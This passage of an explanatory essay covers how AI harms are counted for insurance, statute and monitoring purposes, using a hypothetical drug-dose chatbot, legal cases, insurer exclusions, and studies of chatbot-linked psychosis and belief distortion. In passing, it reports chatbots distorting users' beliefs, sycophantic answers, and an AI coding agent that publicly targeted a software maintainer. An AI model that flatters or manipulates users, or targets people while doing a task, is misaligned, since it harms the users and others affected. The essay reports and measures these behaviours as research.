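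In *SR International Business Insurance v. World Trade Center Properties, LLC* (2006), the Second Circuit upheld the juries' later verdicts. The attack was one occurrence for nine insurers and 20 Lloyd's syndicates, because they had accepted the broker's form, and two occurrences for nine other insurers. The broker had defined "occurrence" broadly to help policyholders avoid paying several deductibles, but the definition helped the insurers in this case because the loss exceeded the limit.

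In the 2003 decision, the court also warned against applying the rules for liability insurance directly to property insurance. A liability insurer pays for its customer's negligence, so a court has little reason to look further back than the negligent act. For the drug-dose developer, this is a reason to count its own mistakes rather than the wrong answers or the distant origins of the flaw.

### When does a hidden injury happen?

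Many liability policies cover injuries that happen during a fixed period, usually a year. This makes it hard to decide which year's policy applies when someone is harmed in one year and falls ill in another. Lawyers call the event that activates a policy the "trigger of coverage", which is unrelated to the input that triggers a model's flaw.

The best-known case is the D.C. Circuit's *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981). Keene had made insulation containing asbestos and faced more than 6,000 lawsuits. Four companies had insured it at different times between 1961 and 1980. Three of the insurers argued that an injury happened only when the disease became apparent. The fourth, Hartford, argued that it happened when the worker inhaled the fibres and that each insurer should pay in proportion to the exposure during its policy.

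The court held that the injury continued from the first inhalation until the disease appeared. It reasoned that if only the appearance of disease counted, insurers could stop selling cover once the danger was known and leave Keene to pay for injuries already developing. It also reasoned that if only exposure counted, a company could be uninsured for hidden injuries that began before it bought its first policy. Keene could therefore choose any policy in force during that period and claim in full up to its limit, but it could not combine the limits of several policies for one injury.

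Suppose a patient follows the chatbot's wrong dosing advice in 2027, liver damage begins in 2028, and a doctor discovers it in 2030. The developer has a new insurer each year.

| Rule | When the injury happens | Policy that responds |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The patient takes the wrong dose | 2027 |
| Actual injury | The liver damage begins | 2028, and perhaps later years if it worsens |
| Manifestation | The disease becomes apparent | 2030 |
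| Continuous, as in *Keene* | From the first dose until the disease is apparent | Any from 2027 to 2030 |

None of these rules would bring in the 2026 policy, even if the flaw had been in the weights since 2026. The *Keene* court pointed out that the injury had to fall within the policy period, even if the occurrence that caused it did not. A dormant flaw in a model's weights damages nobody, unlike asbestos fibres, which keep damaging a worker's lungs after the exposure ends. A person who used the chatbot only for recipes has not been exposed in the relevant sense.

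Many policies for professional mistakes avoid the problem by covering claims made during the policy period, whenever the injury happened. If the patient sued in 2031, the 2031 policy would normally cover the claim. Such a policy would still need a rule for deciding whether the 13 patients had made one claim or 13.

### One violation per scan

When a statute fixes the amount owed for each violation, the number of violations determines the total. For example, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people claim $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one if a company collects their fingerprints or other body measurements without the required notice and consent.

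The restaurant chain White Castle had its employees scan their fingerprints repeatedly. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled four to three that each unlawful scan or transmission created a separate claim. An employee who scanned a finger twice a day for 250 days a year would have 2,500 claims after five years, worth $2.5 million at the lower rate of $1,000 per claim. National Law Review put White Castle's potential damages at up to $17 billion.

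Sidley's *Privacy and Cybersecurity Update* (2023) explains that the court told critics to take concerns about excessive damages to the legislature, and noted that trial judges had discretion over what to award. In August 2024, the legislature changed the law so that repeated collection of the same data from the same person by the same method counts as one violation, with at most one recovery. Under the new rule, the employee's $2.5 million would fall to $1,000.

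In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the change to cases already pending in 2024 (summarised in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*, 2026). Illinois state courts can still disagree, because federal decisions about state law do not bind them.

A similar law for dangerous chatbot answers could count violations by answer or by person. At $1,000 an answer, the developer would owe $671,000 for its 671 wrong doses. If the law counted by person, a user who asked the same question five times would count once. The Illinois rule also separates methods of collection, so its equivalent might count that user twice if both the chatbot and the pharmacy's app gave the wrong dose.

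### Is a repeated falsehood one publication or many?

Defamation cases against newspapers raised the same counting problem. If every copy were a separate wrong, a false story in 100,000 copies could produce 100,000 claims, and selling an old copy could create a new claim decades later. Most American states therefore follow the single-publication rule. One edition of a text counts as one publication, however many people read it, and the time limit for suing runs from when it first appears. A new edition can restart the time limit. England adopted a similar rule for time limits in its Defamation Act 2013.

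Suppose a chatbot tells 671 users that a named accountant went to prison for fraud. American law generally treats separate communications as separate publications, and these answers look more like 671 letters than one edition of a newspaper. The chatbot writes each answer separately for the person who asked, and other people asking the same question may get the truth. The developer could still argue that one version of a model is like one edition, since the same flaw sends the same falsehood to a mass audience.

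The accountant's right to sue could depend on how the false answers are counted. Suppose the state allows one year to sue, the first false answer came on 1 March 2026, and the accountant discovers the problem on 1 May 2027, while the same version is still running. If all the answers count as one publication, the claim is probably too late, but if each counts separately, the accountant can still sue over any false answer given since 1 May 2026.

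Court decisions from 2025 and 2026 do not seem to have resolved this question. *Walters v. OpenAI* involved false statements to one journalist, so the Georgia court did not need to count an audience. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its chatbot kept repeating a falsehood about him months after he had complained, but the two settled that August. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued Google for at least $110 million over false statements in an AI-written search summary. This case is harder. The single-publication rule fits fairly well if a search engine stores one summary and shows it to everyone, but the comparison with letters fits better if it writes a new one for each search.

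### What insurers have written about AI

Insurers also have to consider losses across many customers. A limit of $5 million per occurrence applies to each policyholder separately. If 1,000 businesses with this limit used the same flawed model and each lost at least $5.5 million, insurers would owe $5 billion, even if each business's losses counted as only one occurrence.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's AI agent, but not a failure further upstream that caused a thousand losses at once (Tom's Hardware, *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*). Engineers face the same common-cause problem with identical components. The insurer Chubb warns in its guide for risk managers that AI losses may become "more correlated and systemic".

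Some insurers have responded by excluding AI claims. TechRepublic's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* (2025) reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to limit their exposure. Berkley's form for several kinds of management and professional liability removes cover for any claim arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI, according to P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, a trade newsletter. Under an exclusion that broad, the insurer pays nothing for AI claims, however many occurrences there are.

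John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said in October 2026 that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Some British insurers are instead adding wording that expressly covers AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

Chubb's approach deals most directly with linked losses. Tom's Hardware reports that Chubb has agreed to cover certain AI incidents but excludes any event capable of causing "widespread" incidents simultaneously. A flaw in a popular model could nearly always affect many businesses at once, so on a strict reading the exclusion would usually apply even if the flaw had harmed only one. A company would then be covered for a mistake in its own prompt but not for one in the underlying model, and it might not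 know which had caused the loss.

An insurer that pays many linked claims may want them to count as one event so it can recover from its reinsurer. Suppose it pays $1 million to each of 1,000 customers, and its reinsurance covers losses above $100 million per event, up to $1 billion. The reinsurer pays $900 million if the claims count as one event, and nothing if they count as 1,000. Under Lord Mustill's definition, a faulty update that went live on one day has a reasonable chance of counting as one event, but a flaw that was in the model's weights for a year may not.

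Even a favourable count does not provide enough insurance for the worst cases. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Anthropic warns in the filing for its stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop, modelled on the US scheme for nuclear accidents, for linked losses that private insurers cannot absorb.

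For smaller losses, clearer policy wording would help. Property reinsurers often use an "hours clause" for storm damage, which treats all losses within, say, 72 hours as one event. An AI policy could similarly combine all losses from one version of a model within a year. This rule would be easier to apply than a clause about "the same flaw", because the developer's release records show which version was running, while engineers may never agree on how many flaws it had.

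## When is a rate a better measure than a count?

Insurers have to count occurrences, but someone who wants to know whether a chatbot is getting safer can measure how often it fails for a given amount of use. That rate doesn't depend on where one incident ends and the next begins.

### Incidence, prevalence and exposure

In epidemiology, incidence is the number of new cases of a disease in a period, usually divided by the number of people at risk. Prevalence is the share of people who have the disease at a given time. For technology, dividing by exposure, such as miles driven or conversations held, is often more useful.

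Suppose the drug-dose chatbot has 2 million users who each hold one conversation a day, and each injured patient is ill for 10 days.

| Measure | Before the prompt change | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses per million conversations | 5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong doses per 1,000 answers about the drug | 10 | 1 |
| Incidence: new injuries per million users in 30 days | 3 | 0.3 |
| Prevalence: users ill at one time, per million | 1 | 0.1 |
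| Share of the model's copies with the flaw | 100% | 100% |

When a condition is rare and its level is steady, prevalence is roughly incidence multiplied by average duration. Before the prompt change there are 0.2 new injuries a day, each lasting 10 days, so about two users are injured at any time. If each injury lasted a year, the number of injured users would keep rising until the withdrawal on 1 July, even though the new prompt had cut new injuries by 90%. Prevalence can therefore be slow to show that a fix has worked.

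The choice of exposure matters too. If twice as many people began asking about the drug, wrong doses per million conversations would double even though the chatbot was no worse, but wrong doses per 1,000 answers about the drug would stay the same.

A count is still the right measure for a hospital planning beds or a court compensating patients. If the chatbot's traffic had grown tenfold on 1 May, the rate would correctly show that the prompt had helped, but the chatbot would still have given 10 wrong doses a day and hurt as many people as before.

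The number of chatbot conversations that went badly for users at risk of self-harm may also have risen while the rate fell. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that harmful conversations rose about 1.7-fold between 2024 and 2025, while conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled, from 4 million to 12 million. On those estimates, the share that went badly fell from about 60% to 33%. Both percentages are probably too high because they rely on test results in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI chose those test conversations for their difficulty and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The fall is more believable than the percentages themselves, though Mengesha and colleagues' simulation gave only a 59% chance that use had grown while harm per conversation fell.

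### Why shared flaws make yearly totals jump

Suppose 10 flaws like the drug-dose one arise across the industry in an average year, at random, and each injures 13 people. The yearly mean is 130 injuries. Because the injuries come in batches, the total varies much more than it would if each injury had a separate cause. Statisticians describe this with a compound Poisson distribution:

- Mean: E[S] = λ × E[X]
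- Variance: Var(S) = λ × E[X²]

Here S is the year's total, λ is the average number of flaws a year, and X is the number of harm events that one flaw causes. The variance is 10 × 13², or 1,690, so the standard deviation is √1,690, or about 41. For 130 independent injuries, the standard deviation would be √130, or about 11.

Real flaws differ in size, which makes the total less stable still:

| How an average of 130 injuries a year arises | Standard deviation |
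|---|---|
| 130 independent injuries | 11 |
| 10 flaws that injure 13 people each | 41 |
| 5 flaws that injure 26 people each | 58 |
| 10 flaws, of which nine in ten injure 1 person and one in ten injures 121 | 121 |

The third row could describe a market where more people use fewer models. The average harm is the same, but harm varies more from year to year.

Suppose a newspaper reports that injuries rose 30%, from 130 to 169. If injuries were independent, chance would produce a difference that large between two successive years only about 2% of the time. If they instead came from an average of 10 flaws a year, each causing 13 injuries, it would do so about 57% of the time, because 39 injuries is only three flaws. The change between two years would have to reach about 114 injuries before chance became an unlikely explanation. A fall for which a company claims credit could likewise be due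 to chance.

Dividing by exposure does not remove the extra uncertainty that arises when one flaw causes many injuries. If 130 injuries came from 10 flaws, the injury rate is about as uncertain as a count of 10, which has a standard deviation of 32% of its mean. Treating the 130 injuries as independent would give 9%. An analyst should therefore calculate the uncertainty from the number of flaws where that is known, and check whether one flaw accounts for most of a change in the rate.

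The formula also assumes that flaws arise independently. If one faulty web page causes errors in several companies' models in the same year, the totals will vary even more.

### Disease surveillance applied to incident records

Public health agencies often work with late and incomplete reports. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried these agencies' methods on the AI Incident Database to place each type of harm in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They corrected for reporting delays, divided incident counts by a measure of exposure and took account of media attention.

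Driverless cars offered a way to check the results, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year. The AIID had 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025, and none in 57% of those months.

The database tracked the mandatory reports poorly. It had at most 4 incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. When the researchers assigned phases separately from each source, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Allowing for late news coverage made little difference.

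The mileage data covered only December 2020 to November 2024. Over that period, incidents stayed roughly flat and incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this to mean that growth in driving, not worsening safety, explains the incidents. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are also compatible with no change in the rate.

There was no equivalent of mileage to divide deepfake incidents by, so the researchers instead used the GitHub stars of eight deepfake tools. Programmers give these stars to software projects they like. The researchers halved the weight of each star every 24 months. After adjusting for Google searches for "deepfake", they found that the risk signal rose in March 2022, about a year before the number of incidents surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months.

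The timing held up under different settings, but stars are a weak measure of exposure. Someone who makes a fake with a commercial app adds no star, and a programmer may star a tool without ever using it. The phase labels are also uncertain. The full six-phase scheme classed the years after March 2022 as "endemic mitigated", but the paper's preferred label is "endemic unmitigated" because no outside measure had been shown to reduce the risk.

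Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one input. In their driverless-car example, they identified Waymo's arrival in California, Cruise's expansion and Cruise's withdrawal by reading the AIID reports. They acknowledge that these events changed how many cars were on the road and do not show how safe each car was.

### A stress test of rules built for events

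Even a well-kept list of incidents can miss harm that never takes the form of an event. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, looked for such gaps by designing a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, then working ten cases through it. The procedure has eight criteria:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military?
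3. Does it need immediate escalation because a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, somebody took a model's weights, or the developer lost control?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents in a set period? If so, assessors judge them as a group.
5. Has it caused a recognised type of harm, and was the harm severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
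7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The answers lead to one of three results. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-backed cyber-espionage with Claude Code; Grok's sexualised images; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; Russian disinformation planted in AI training data |
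| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an AI coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The early criteria have a large effect on which cases are counted, as the discarded ones show. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in the ricin plot, and the targeting systems fell under a military exclusion. In the school shooting, AI could have been used to detect the danger but did not cause it.

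The procedure worked reliably for severe events with a clear start and a clear role for AI. It was less reliable for psychological harm and the Grok images, where each conversation or picture fell below the threshold on its own. The fourth criterion, based on DORA's rule on recurring incidents, let the assessors consider the conversations or pictures in each case together, and both cases were escalated.

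That success is less convincing than it looks. Neither case reached the "severe" level in any category of harm. Each scored one level lower in several categories, but the procedure had no rule for combining scores across categories, so the assessors' judgement seems to have decided the result. The procedure's designers also applied it, and Gomez and colleagues accept that others might have judged the cases differently.

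They also identify weaknesses in existing laws. Most reporting duties begin only after harm is confirmed, but a developer that sees its model help with a weapon may never learn what happened next. Many rules assess each incident separately. Some use tests that a developer cannot apply to its own data, such as whether fundamental rights were infringed.

The fourth weakness is the most relevant to lasting flaws. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for continuing harm spread thinly over many people, with no clear start, end or single event. Their main example is psychological harm from chatbots. Because such harm is always present and always international, a rule that raises an alarm whenever harm is happening across borders will raise it all the time. Regulators must then either accept a permanent alarm, which gives them no new information, or ignore the harm.

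The drug-dose flaw has a release date and a cause that engineers could remove, so it is not quite a standing condition. Wrong medical advice from chatbots in general is much closer to one, because developers may correct one wrong dose after another while new models introduce others. The harm then continues even though each flaw ends.

### What the developers' figures measure

Gomez and colleagues cite figures from OpenAI and Anthropic to show how large standing conditions can be. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Raicu notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million, which would make 0.07% about 560,000 people.

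OpenAI reported suicidal thoughts separately from the 0.07%, though Gomez and colleagues describe that figure as including them. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap.

These are signs of illness among users, whatever caused them. Some people would have had psychosis or mania without using ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. Measuring the flaw requires knowing how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI says an update cut unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in real traffic, but does not give the rate that remained.

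Rare conditions are also easy to overcount. Suppose 0.02% of users show these signs, and the detection system finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. The measured prevalence would be about 0.07%, more than three times the true figure. OpenAI warns about false positives of this kind, though missed cases would lower the estimate.

We cannot calculate a yearly figure from a weekly one alone. With 560,000 people showing signs each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if they were the same people every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week.

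In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied the potential of conversations with Claude to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They used 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another graded the rest for this potential, from "none" to "severe".

| What the conversation showed | Share of conversations |
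|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | About 1 in 6,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action out of line with their values | 0.018% |

Agreeing that there is a government plot would count as severe, whether or not the user already believed in it. The last two rows are closer to actual harm, but they rely on what users said in the same conversation, such as "you've opened my eyes" or an expression of regret. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never tell Claude.

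Grading errors could have the opposite effect. More than 95% of the system's grades were within one level of a human's, but a one-level error matters here because moderate distortion of beliefs was about five times as common as severe distortion. If the system had wrongly graded 5% of the moderate cases as severe, those cases would make up about a quarter of the ones it called severe.

OpenAI's 0.07% and the 0.076% for Claude can't be compared, because OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness in a given week, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude's answers might mislead someone.

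The rate also depends on what people discuss. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. If more programmers began using Claude, the overall rate would fall even with no change in its advice on relationships.

Sharma and colleagues also found a rise between late 2024 and late 2025, which Gomez and colleagues cite as an increase in prevalence. The rise comes from a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. In its summary of the study, Anthropic says that changes in who gives feedback, or in which conversations they rate, could explain the rise.

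Newer figures do not update the older ones. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and found sycophantic answers in 9% of those seeking personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. These rates measure how often Claude was too agreeable, not how often users came to believe something false. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate of the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania. The July 2026 system card for its GPT-Live voice models includes mental health scores, but OpenAI says they are "not a guide to safety performance across all production traffic".

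Hospital records alone cannot give the rate of AI psychosis among chatbot users. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of such cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis. This figure describes the patients, but calculating a group's risk also requires the number of chatbot users in that group.

### Monitoring against a tolerance

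For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose that developers track the level of harm continuously and report abnormal changes. Banks already do something similar with fraud. They expect some losses every month, compare actual losses with a baseline, and escalate if they exceed a set tolerance.

The proposal has three steps, and the order matters:

1. Developers and regulators agree on categories of harm, so that figures from different companies describe the same thing.
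2. Developers measure those categories continuously, not in occasional studies.
3. Regulators set the changes that companies must report, such as a sudden spike, a sustained rise or a level above a fixed threshold.

If regulators skipped the first two steps, each company would in effect choose its own baseline. Basel II, the international rules for banks, had to set common categories of loss before anyone could compare losses between banks.

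Some of the tools for the second step exist. In February 2026 Anthropic began a pilot in which outside researchers write a fixed set of questions and Claude answers them for each conversation in a sample. Repeating the questions on a new sample every month could produce a baseline, if the same version of Claude answered them each time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presents aggregated data on how people use ChatGPT over time, which might help measure exposure.

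A tolerance also has to allow for one flaw causing several injuries. Suppose a regulator knows that injuries average 130 a year and sets the alarm at 153, which is two standard deviations above the average if injuries are independent. If the injuries instead come from an average of 10 flaws a year, each causing 13 injuries, the alarm would go off in about 30% of years even when the underlying rate hasn't changed. The regulator would need either a higher threshold or a separate count of new flaws.

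Like CUSUM, an alarm that responds only to changes would miss a flaw that was there from the first day, as the drug-dose flaw was.

### Error budgets

Software companies often use a fixed limit that avoids this problem. A team sets a target for the share of requests that must succeed, and its error budget is the number of failures it can have without missing that target. At a target of 99.99%, a chatbot with 60 million conversations a month has a budget of 6,000 failures. A team that uses up its budget typically stops releasing new features and works on reliability.

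An error budget counts failed requests, so nobody has to decide when an outage began or ended. If the drug-dose chatbot went down completely for 30 minutes, about 42,000 conversations would fail, assuming even traffic. A fault that broke 1% of conversations would cause the same number of failures in about 50 hours. A log of outages might include the first as one incident and omit the second, but both would use the same amount of the budget.

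A single budget for all failures is weak because it counts a slow reply the same as a dangerous dose. The original flaw causes 300 wrong doses a month, only 5% of the 6,000 failures allowed. The developer would need a separate budget for dangerous advice. If that budget allowed one wrong dose per million conversations, the limit would be 60 a month, and the original chatbot would exceed it in about six days. Someone would also have to check answers for wrong doses.

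### Does a tolerance excuse steady harm?

With the new prompt, the chatbot gives about 30 wrong doses a month. That is half of what the stricter budget allows, but it still injures someone every 50 days on average. A developer could cite the budget and do nothing more, even if a simple filter would prevent most of the remaining injuries.

This is a serious objection to setting tolerances, and it applies most strongly to alarms that measure only change. A company that starts with a bad record benefits from such alarms, because its high baseline makes the next bad month look normal. A fixed ceiling is better in this respect. The Bank of England, for example, requires firms to set "impact tolerances", the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable, whatever the firm's past performance.

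Harm can grow even when the rate stays below a fixed ceiling. If the chatbot's traffic grew tenfold with the new prompt in place, the rate would still be 0.5 wrong doses per million conversations, but injuries would return to about six a month. Mengesha and colleagues likewise note that, under their own classification, a falling rate can accompany large and rising harm. A regulator could guard against this by limiting the number of injuries as well as the rate.

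Without a tolerance, the harm would still occur, and regulators would be less likely to notice when it got worse. The objection is to using the tolerance as permission. A regulator can treat it as the level at which a company must act, and still expect the company to fix known flaws below that level when the fix is cheap. A patient injured while the chatbot was within the tolerance could also still sue.
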